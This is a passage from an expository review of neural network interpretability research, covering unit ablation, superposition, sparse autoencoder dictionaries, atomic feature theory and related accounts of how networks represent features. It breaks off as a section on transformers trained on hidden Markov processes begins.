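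The images that most strongly activated single units and those that most strongly activated random directions looked equally meaningful as groups. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, an influential photograph classifier from 2012, gave similar results. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

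This experiment produced rows of images that looked alike, but no numerical score. It also covered only the extreme end of each direction. Images that lie furthest along any direction are likely to have similar activation vectors, so they will often resemble one another even if the direction has no consistent meaning elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that such an analysis does not explain a network's behaviour on other inputs.

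Network dissection replaces this visual judgement with a measurement. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. For each unit, the method finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. It then enlarges the activation map to the size of the image, marks the region above the threshold, and compares this region with the labelled one:

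IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and the method adds up the pixels in the intersection and in the union over many images before dividing. If the unit's region has 100 pixels, the concept covers 300 and they share 40, the IoU is 40/360, or 0.11. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since a unit with 100 active pixels would reach 0.04 with only 10 of them on a concept that covers 160. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

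The experimenters then tested whether individual units matched concepts better than other directions in the space did. They applied a random rotation to the activation vectors of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the units did, whereas they should have matched about as many if meaningful directions were common throughout the space. Partial rotations reduced the number of matches by less.

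The experimenters also retrained the later layers of a similar network on each code. Its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original code and to 51.7% with the rotated one, so the network could classify scenes almost equally well from a code whose individual axes matched far fewer concepts.

The study also helps explain the earlier result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated axis looked consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Szegedy and colleagues inspected only the top images, which would not have revealed this difference.

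The measurement depends on which concepts people chose to label. Olah and colleagues found units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which can help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Such a unit could score poorly if no label described what it detects. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because units may match concepts better than an average direction does while some other set of directions matches them better still.

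The advantage of units also depends on training. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. ReLU favours the unit axes in networks trained with or without batch normalisation, so it alone cannot explain how many meaningful units a network has.

### Removing single units

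A unit can match a concept without contributing much to the network's decisions. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is its average activation for the class that excites it most and μ₂ is its average for all the other classes. The value is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the network's loss increased on new images.

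Selective units were no more important than others. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from removal was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. There was also no sign that selective units mattered more in a larger network trained on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods that focus on highly selective units may be misleading.

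They also found that networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that generalised best withstood removals better than the five that generalised worst. The networks that generalised better therefore depended less on any single direction, as one would expect of a distributed code.

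However, class selectivity differs from feature selectivity. A unit that detects fur perfectly might respond equally to cats, dogs, deer and horses and to none of the other six classes in CIFAR-10, which would give it a class selectivity of only 0.5. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured feature selectivity and that their results might not extend to it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit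 that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of this could be chance, because the largest change across 365 classes will usually look substantial. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, which harmed the worst-affected class less than removing single units did. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to harm the class it affected most. Their results confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall importance, so the disagreement between the two studies was less about the data than about which measure of importance to use.

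In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues extended the test to groups of units in VGG-16, another scene classifier. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class in the training images, then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on new images. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives accuracy on all 365 classes and on the simpler task of telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

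| Units removed | All classes | Ski resort or not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 81.4% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | Not given | 64.0% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| The other 492 | 2.1% | 77.7% |

Results were similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

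These figures support a moderate version of feature detection. Single units were partly special in these networks, since they matched concepts better than random directions did and removing them had more specific effects. The networks also classified scenes partly by detecting things such as beds and snow. But no single unit in this layer stood for "ski resort". The network represented that class by a combination of units, many of which also served other classes, and the units that best matched a concept tended to be important for many classes. In the terms of Hinton's lecture, the code was roughly local for snow and distributed for ski resorts.

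Bau and colleagues found that context also mattered when they changed units in a network that generates pictures. Turning off 20 units associated with trees removed more than half of the tree pixels from pictures of churches. Other objects stayed intact, and parts of buildings appeared where trees had hidden them. Turning on 20 units associated with doors could add a door to a building but not to the sky. The effect of even a clearly labeled unit therefore depended on what the other units represented.

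### Training a network to avoid selective units

Ablation tests whether a trained network relies on a unit, but not whether a network needs units of that kind. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed the second question by changing the loss to

loss = classification error − α × (average class selectivity)

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, penalising selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

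Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved selective features from single units to directions that combine several units. They searched the penalised networks for the most selective directions they could find. Selectivity had fallen in those directions too, so a simple rotation does not explain the result.

This is compatible with the damage from removing the bed unit, because one network can depend on a selective unit while another, trained differently, does the same task without one. The digit classifier to which Braun and colleagues gave elephant-shaped activations is a more extreme example. Training may therefore produce units with clear meanings, but the task does not require them. The study by Leavitt and Morcos has the same limit as the earlier work by Morcos and colleagues, because a network with little class selectivity could still have units that detect fur or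 wheels.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units respond to several different things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, and they call such units polysemantic. Images generated to activate it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs or shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that all three share. Describing a polysemantic unit takes several names, which is a different difficulty from finding the right name for the cup detector's single meaning.

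Units with several meanings make circuits harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations, and an experimenter cannot adjust or explain one of them without the rest. InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues attributed this to superposition.

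A direction can have a clear meaning even if no single unit does. Suppose cats produce activations of (2, 1) in two units and cars produce (1, 2), so each unit responds to both. The combination (2a₁ − a₂)/3 equals 1 for cats and 0 for cars, and (2a₂ − a₁)/3 equals 0 for cats and 1 for cars. An experimenter who examined each unit alone would find two mixed detectors, although the layer separates cats from cars perfectly.

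The rotation test could not reveal such directions, because random rotations are unlikely to find them. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports a comparison between units and directions chosen by an algorithm. The experimenters selected 80 units from ResNet50, an image classifier. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and collected the activations of its whole layer in a table A. They then approximated this table as a product,

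A ≈ UV

in which no entry of U or V is negative. Each row of V is a direction, and U gives its strength in each image. From the resulting set, they chose the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

Human observers then judged how coherent each unit or direction was. They saw nine images that activated it strongly, nine that activated it weakly, and two new images, and chose which new image belonged with the strong group. In three experiments, 560 participants gave 15,720 responses. Participants found the directions significantly easier to interpret than the units, and the advantage was greatest in the deepest layers. Removing a direction also reduced the network's score for its predicted class more than removing a unit did.

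A participant could sometimes succeed without understanding the feature. For example, if all the weakly activating images showed monkeys, the participant could rule out the new image with a monkey. The second experiment reduced this problem by choosing weakly activating images from categories similar to those of the strongly activating ones.

The design still favours the directions somewhat. The algorithm fitted them to images that activated the unit and then picked the most dominant direction, so it would tend to isolate one group of similar images from a mixed set. The task also concentrates on strong activations, as the 2013 experiment did. The result is still consistent with network dissection, since units can be better than random directions and worse than directions chosen to separate the patterns that units mix. It supports feature detection by directions more than feature detection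 by single units. The title's contrast between "local" and "distributed" can obscure this, because each of these distributed directions is meant to represent one feature.

More recent experiments require observers to do more than choose between two images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examines large vision models such as DINOv3, which learns from images without human labels. In one task, participants see images that strongly activate a feature, with the active regions highlighted, then click where they expect the feature to appear in a new image. In another, they describe the feature in their own words. If the feature is a floppy ear, someone who notices only that the examples all contain dogs could pass the older test but would have trouble clicking on the right place.

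## Sparse dictionaries in language models

Olah and colleagues attributed the mixed units in InceptionV1 to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by using directions that are not all perpendicular. Superposition should be even more necessary in language models, because they handle far more concepts than any of their layers has dimensions. Since 2023, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to search language models for these feature directions. The resulting dictionaries contain many entries that people can name, but researchers disagree about whether these entries are the parts that make up the model's representations.

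### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values *x* into fewer hidden dimensions and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the network uses the same directions to read the features back. With two hidden dimensions and five features that were active most of the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two features that counted most in the loss and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

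If the five directions have length 1 and are spaced 72° apart around a circle, the dot product is cos 72°, or 0.309, for neighbouring directions and cos 144°, or −0.809, for non-neighbouring ones. A bias of −0.309 cancels what an active feature of strength 1 adds to its neighbours' readings. The table gives the outputs for active features of this strength.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
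|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network identifies it correctly, but the reading is somewhat too low. It also identifies two neighbouring features correctly when both are active. When features 1 and 3 are both active, they interfere with each other, and each gives only 1 − 0.809 = 0.191 before the bias. This is below the threshold of 0.309, so the network misses both. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each. Its total of 0.618 exceeds the threshold, so the network wrongly detects feature 2.

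A better readout cannot fully solve this problem. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so if feature strengths can vary, activating features 1 and 3 together produces the same hidden vector as activating feature 2 weakly on its own.

The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse. If each feature is active independently with probability *p*, a non-adjacent pair occurs p/(1 − p) times as often as a single active feature, which is 1/99 as often at p = 0.01 and equally often at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, the pentagon's total squared error averages about 0.006, compared with 0.030 for a network that stores two features perfectly and guesses the average for the other three. At p = 0.5, the pentagon is worse, with an error of 1.47 compared with 0.75.

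A code in superposition fits both the feature description and the distributed one. Each of the five features has its own direction, but the first hidden unit has a nonzero value in all five patterns (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31). The code is therefore distributed in the sense of the 1986 chapter, but it can still be split into a sum of parts that each have their own meaning.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a unit can respond to more than one feature without superposition. If two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both units respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular and don't interfere. For superposition, Shi and colleagues therefore require that the directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover the features.

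Successful recovery depends on both the decoder and the loss. If two rarely active features share one dimension, with h = x₁ − x₂, then ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover whichever feature is active and fail only when both are. The best linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The informal post *alternative models of superposition* describes a loss that counts only errors on active features, so it does not penalize false positives. With this loss, dozens of features fit into two dimensions.

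### The linear representation hypothesis

The view that activations are weighted sums of feature directions is known as the linear representation hypothesis:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where each *a* is a direction and each *z* is the strength of a feature. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adopt a distinction that Lewis Smith drew in 2024. In the strong version, all the features that a network uses are directions. In the weak version, some are. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, but almost nothing could refute the weak one.

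Whether a representation looks linear also depends on how the experimenter defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate, but accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. In two language models, linear representations appeared for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs such as companies and their chief executives.

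Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often combine. Linear representation means that the equation above holds. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each strength. A probe with weights *bᵢ* produces

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

The first dot product should be 1 and the others close to 0. Suppose that at most *k* features are active, with strengths of at most 1, and that an error of ε is acceptable. It is then enough for every unwanted dot product to be smaller than ε/k. Random directions in *d* dimensions typically have dot products of about 1/√d, so *d* has to grow roughly as k². It also has to grow with log *m*, because among more features the largest overlap will be larger. Garg and colleagues prove that a width proportional to

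k² log m

is enough, and that no arrangement can do much better than this. With a suitable non-linear decoder, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough.

These bounds allow a great deal of superposition. With *k* fixed, doubling the width roughly squares the number of features that a layer can hold. The width must grow much faster to have more features active at once. Doubling the number of active features requires about four times the width with linear probes, but only about twice the width with the best non-linear decoder. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probes does not change the width they need by much. The two features that shared one dimension are consistent with the result, because Garg and colleagues require accurate readings for every combination of *k* features, including unlikely ones.

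A feature can have two different directions, the one the network adds to the activations and the one a probe uses to detect the feature. If "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1), the two additions overlap strongly, but a probe along (1, −1) detects only "cat" and a probe along (0, 1) detects only "happy". Steering with a feature's probe direction may therefore add something quite different from what the network adds.

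Shi and colleagues also cite a result showing that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

In practice, researchers know neither the features nor their directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns both from a large sample of activation vectors. In the standard form given by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

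z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

and minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

Column *j* of W_dec is one entry in the dictionary, and *zⱼ* is how strongly the SAE uses that entry. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as the vector has dimensions. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises the use of entries.

Suppose *h* is a single direction of length 1 multiplied by a strength *s*. The loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if *s* is below λ/2. The penalty therefore removes weak entries and understates strong ones by λ/2. A common alternative, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*.

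The loss also has an inferential interpretation. Treat the strengths as hidden causes, each with a prior density proportional to exp(−z/s₀), and suppose that *h* is the weighted sum of the directions plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

‖h − ĥ‖²/(2σ²) + Σⱼ zⱼ/s₀

Multiplying this by 2σ² gives the SAE's loss, with λ = 2σ²/s₀. An SAE therefore approximates the most probable set of causes in one pass, as the recognition network of a Helmholtz machine estimates causes from data. In the pentagon, the penalty is lower for feature 2 alone at strength 0.618 than for features 1 and 3 at full strength, so the SAE's best estimate would be feature 2 alone. This generative model describes how activations arise from dictionary entries, but the language model need not perform such inference itself.

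In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and a separate group including Hoagy Cunningham and Robert Huben, trained SAEs on small transformers. They found entries for DNA sequences, legal terms and words beginning with "w". In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Leo Gao and colleagues applied it to GPT-4. A 34-million-entry dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet contained an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising its strength made the model more likely to talk about the bridge. These experiments showed that many entries have recognisable meanings and affect the output, but not that another dictionary would contain the same entries.

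### Dictionaries that disagree

Dictionaries vary with size as well as with random seed. An entry for a broad topic in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found a San Francisco entry in a small dictionary and entries for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio in a larger one.

The loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can by itself favor dictionary entries that combine features. Suppose a text about a dog activates a "pet" direction and a perpendicular "dog" direction, each with strength 1, and a text about a cat activates "pet" and "cat" in the same way. The sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths of the active entries. A dictionary with three separate entries uses two of them for each text, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with two combined entries, "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", rebuilds the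 same vectors using one entry of strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The combined dictionary is smaller and has the lower loss, but it has no entry active for every pet.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and target number of active entries. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions; one found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

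This setting is harder than many real ones if real feature directions are about as unrelated as random ones. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference is typically almost half as large as a feature's own signal. With 80 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, it would be about a fifth as large as the signal. The experiment still shows that a dictionary can account for most of the variance without containing the features that produced it.

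The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that were partly random. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder weights stayed at theirs, which largely determined in advance when each entry would be active. In a third, each dictionary direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The table gives their reported scores for these baselines and for fully trained SAEs.

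| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions of entries | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detection of known properties from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about an entity and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores resemble the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that the top images for a random direction look as meaningful as those for a unit. The scores are evidence against the measures more than against the dictionaries, because none of the baselines is fully random. Even a dictionary with random directions can learn when to use each entry. The version with limited movement also has more freedom than the threshold of 0.8 suggests, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with a real feature. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions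 would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter test would be to check whether separately trained dictionaries contain the same entries.

### The atomic theory

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that dictionaries differ because each finds only part of a fixed set of features, which they call atoms. They assume that every representation is an exact weighted sum of at most *K* of the *M* atoms, and that different sparse combinations always give clearly different vectors. The pentagon meets the second condition if only one feature can be active at a time, but not if two can, since features 1 and 3 together can give the same vector as feature 2.

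Their uniqueness theorem also requires every combination of *K* atoms to occur in the inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions, any exact dictionary with the same number of entries, and at most *K* active at once, must be the atomic one, apart from the order of its entries. No exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer than *K* active entries, and one with fewer entries in total must use at least 2*K* of them on some input. The theorem does not rule out a larger dictionary that uses *K* or more entries at a time.

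They illustrate the idea with someone who has always seen trees beside sidewalks and invents the word "sidewalktree" for both. This saves words until a tree appears alone. The speaker then needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk part of its meaning, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been more efficient.

Real SAEs are usually too small to contain every atom, and they rebuild activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, the recovery principle. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that atom *i* is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms beyond the *m* most common. If no atom always accompanies another, a good dictionary with *m* entries and the right sparsity recovers every atom for which

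pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more and more of the common atoms and keep those already found. The guarantee is weak. If the probabilities fall as 1/i², the number of atoms that it covers grows only with the square root of *m*, so a dictionary 32 times as large gains less than six times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

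The principle leads to three predictions:

- Many features in a small dictionary should also appear in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
- Large enough dictionaries should contain both broad features and the narrower ones that belong to them.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector for comparing or finding texts. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on vectors from 90 million texts, and counted two entries as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

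In dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% of those for the Nemotron model had a match in every larger dictionary. Comparing entries by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

The second prediction was tested by training dictionaries with 16,384 entries on different collections of text. One comparison was between datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets that were not. Across all the pairs, 26% to 59% of the dictionary directions matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components, whose median was 1%. Similar data alone would therefore not make every method find the same directions.

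For the third prediction, they used labelled hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species. The dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 entries gave the best recovery at every level. The prefixes starting with "a" show how a broad feature can disappear and return as dictionary size increases. With 512 entries, one entry was active for at least 88% of the inputs with each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 entries, the broad entry was active for only 24% of the "ab" inputs, and most of the rest activated a new entry that mixed "a" with "ab". With 131,072 entries, a broad "a" entry was again active for at least 93% of the inputs with each prefix, and every two-letter prefix also had its own entry.

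Peng and colleagues call the mixed entries molecules. When they let the smaller dictionaries use as many entries at a time as the largest ones, the temporary loss disappeared, which suggests that too strict a limit on active entries was the main cause. The same account explains some entries with several meanings, such as one in a dictionary of 4,096 that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate entries for these. However, this analysis treats the largest dictionary's entries as atoms, so it cannot rule out that they would split further.

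The matches are better evidence than the scores that Korznikov and colleagues criticised. Suppose two dictionaries start from different random directions, and each entry has to keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value. Two entries that moved as far as possible towards the same real feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.36, well below the threshold for a match, so these partly random dictionaries would fail the test.

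But the tests cover only embedding vectors, which are the final output of their models. They do not show that the residual stream of a language model consists of atoms, which Peng and colleagues name as the next thing to test. They also cannot show that later layers use the matched features, because no layers follow the embedding. Around 30% of the directions in the smaller dictionaries lacked a match somewhere. Between the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, about 11,000 entries matched by activity at the 0.7 threshold, which is a substantial shared vocabulary but only roughly 8% of the entries.

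### Circular features and combinations

Related features can form a shape that a list of directions leaves out. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. If the days are equally spaced around a circle, they are about 51° apart, and adding two days means turning by about 103° from any starting day. Neither coordinate stands for anything by itself, so the natural unit is the whole plane. Lee and colleagues list other counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, including spirals for numbers and concentric patterns for a token's position.

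A dictionary can still reconstruct the circle exactly, with one entry for each day. But a list of seven entries does not show which days are neighbours, and adding days would require 49 separate facts instead of one rotation. Peng and colleagues reply that correlations between feature strengths can produce such shapes even when the feature directions are unrelated, and they found small groups of entries that traced out shapes for dates and colour codes. The shapes are therefore compatible with atomic features, but this does not establish which description matches the computation. If a model uses the circle, rotating an activation vector within the circle's plane should shift the model's answer by the corresponding number of days.

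Smith criticised what he called the "strong feature hypothesis", the view that a complete list of features, each with a clear meaning, would explain the whole model. For example, a model that represents three colours and three shapes needs six features, two of which are active for each object. A larger dictionary could have nine entries, such as "red circle" and "blue square", with only one active at a time. The larger dictionary would look more detailed but would hide how the model combines colours with shapes.

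The uniqueness theorem would exclude the nine-entry dictionary only if colours and shapes appeared in every combination with freely varying strengths. In the example, no object is both red and blue, and every red circle may produce the same vector, so the theorem does not apply. The nine-entry dictionary then reconstructs every vector with fewer active entries, so a sparsity penalty favours it.

Smith also argued that a network may contain knowledge without having a feature for it. A chess program can follow the rule for how knights move because of how its parts interact, even if no direction represents the rule. Conversely, a direction may track an intermediate step, like a loop counter in a program, that corresponds to nothing in the input. Saying that a model recognises Arabic using an Arabic feature also leaves unexplained how the model computes that feature. The atomic theory does not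 answer these objections, because it concerns the form of a representation and not the computation that produces it.

### Fillers and roles

Word order is another kind of structure that a plain list of features leaves out. A representation that simply adds vectors for 2, 1 and 7 cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks combine each content item, or filler, with its position, or role. In their tensor product representations, the code is

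h = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where ⊗ multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector. Suppose John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), and the person who hits is (1, 0) and the person who gets hit is (0, 1). "John hit Mary" then gives (1, 0, 0, 1), and "Mary hit John" gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The plain sum of the two names would be (1, 1) both times. A linear operation recovers who is in each role, provided that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. This resembles the proposal of Hinton and colleagues for patterns that combine an identity with a role, and it also makes it easy to translate between John as the person who hits and John as the person who gets hit.

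Zhang and McCoy trained a separate encoder to build such codes and matched them, through a linear map, to the activations of trained networks. They first tested small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on copying or reversing six numbers. The codes explained about 94% of the variance in the hidden states, and when the researchers substituted the codes for those states, the networks still gave the right answer 99.97% of the time. Zhang and McCoy also tested the method on sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. The codes explained more than 90% of the variance in three embedding models but only somewhat more than 60% in three language models. The researchers specified a fixed structure for all these inputs in advance, so it is less clear how well the method would work on ordinary text.

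This proposal is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis if each pair of a filler and a role counts as one feature. The 77 occupations would then need 154 features, one for each occupation as subject and one for each as object. Under the filler-role account, these 154 directions are all built from 77 occupation vectors and two role vectors. An SAE could find all the pairs without revealing this relation. Zhang and McCoy also used their fitted codes to construct linear probes and SAEs, which performed about as well as ones trained in the usual way. We would therefore expect those methods to succeed under either account, so their success does not favour a list of independent features.

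### What later layers do with a direction

The dictionaries so far describe activations without reference to what the next layers do with them. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues object that the meaning of a direction can depend on its strength. Suppose the next layer takes an activation a and computes ReLU(a) and ReLU(2a − 3). It outputs (1, 0) when a is 1 and (2, 1) when a is 2, so doubling the activation changes the direction of the output. When they scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

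Black and colleagues instead describe a network by which of its ReLU units are on. Each pattern of on and off units corresponds to a region of activation space, called a polytope, in which the rest of the network acts as one linear function plus a constant. A direction's meaning can stay the same throughout a region and change at the boundary. The regions describe a ReLU network exactly, but their number grows exponentially with the number of units, so researchers have to group them to say anything useful. Black and colleagues argue that a label for a direction should come with the range over which it holds, but they do not suggest abandoning directions. Many of the changes in meaning they observed were between related categories, such as cheetahs and other big cats.

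Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, look for features in the local function instead of the activations. For each input, they calculate how each output of a part of the network would respond to a small change in each activation, then sum the responses over all outputs. They call the resulting vector a centroid and propose that features are directions among centroids. If a layer computes 2h₁ and ignores h₂, the centroid is (2, 0). A probe can still read h₂ from the activations, but h₂ does not appear in the centroid because it has no influence on the output. In a test with coloured pictures of clothing, they report that using centroids made probes less likely to pick up a colour feature that the classifier did not use. This addresses the difference between decoding and use that Tiwari and colleagues measured. However, summing over outputs can hide real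 effects. If one output is h₂ and another is −h₂, the responses cancel and the centroid is zero, although both outputs depend entirely on h₂.

Researchers can also define a feature by the effect of removing it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did this with three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 entries. For every context in which an entry was active, they rebuilt the activations with and without it and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. The changes for a given entry rarely pointed in much the same direction across contexts, which suggests that few entries had one stable meaning for the output.

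Hoang and colleagues compared value-like entries with pointer-like entries. Value-like entries carry fixed information, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like entries support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that followed it. The effects of value-like entries more often stayed within a few directions, though usually more than one, while those of pointer-like entries were mostly scattered.

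An entry can have a consistent function even when its effects on the output are scattered. For example, an entry that helps to copy a word should raise the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of a different word in the next. The comparison between the groups is less secure than the results within each, because Hoang and colleagues selected the groups by different methods and found thousands of value-like entries in each SAE but only between 4 and 78 entries for each pointer-like task. Even an entry with a clear description can change the output in different ways from one prompt to the next, so anyone using it for steering has to measure its effect across many contexts.

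## Transformers trained on a hidden Markov process

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the parts of a model's activations without specifying in advance what those parts are. To test the inferential description, they instead fix the process that generates the data and compute the correct beliefs before looking at any activations. Since 2024, several groups have done this with transformers trained on the output of hidden Markov models, for which those beliefs are easy to compute.

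### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model has a fixed set of states that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a token and either moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For each token *x*, the entry in row *i* and column *j* of a transition matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the model, starting in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*.

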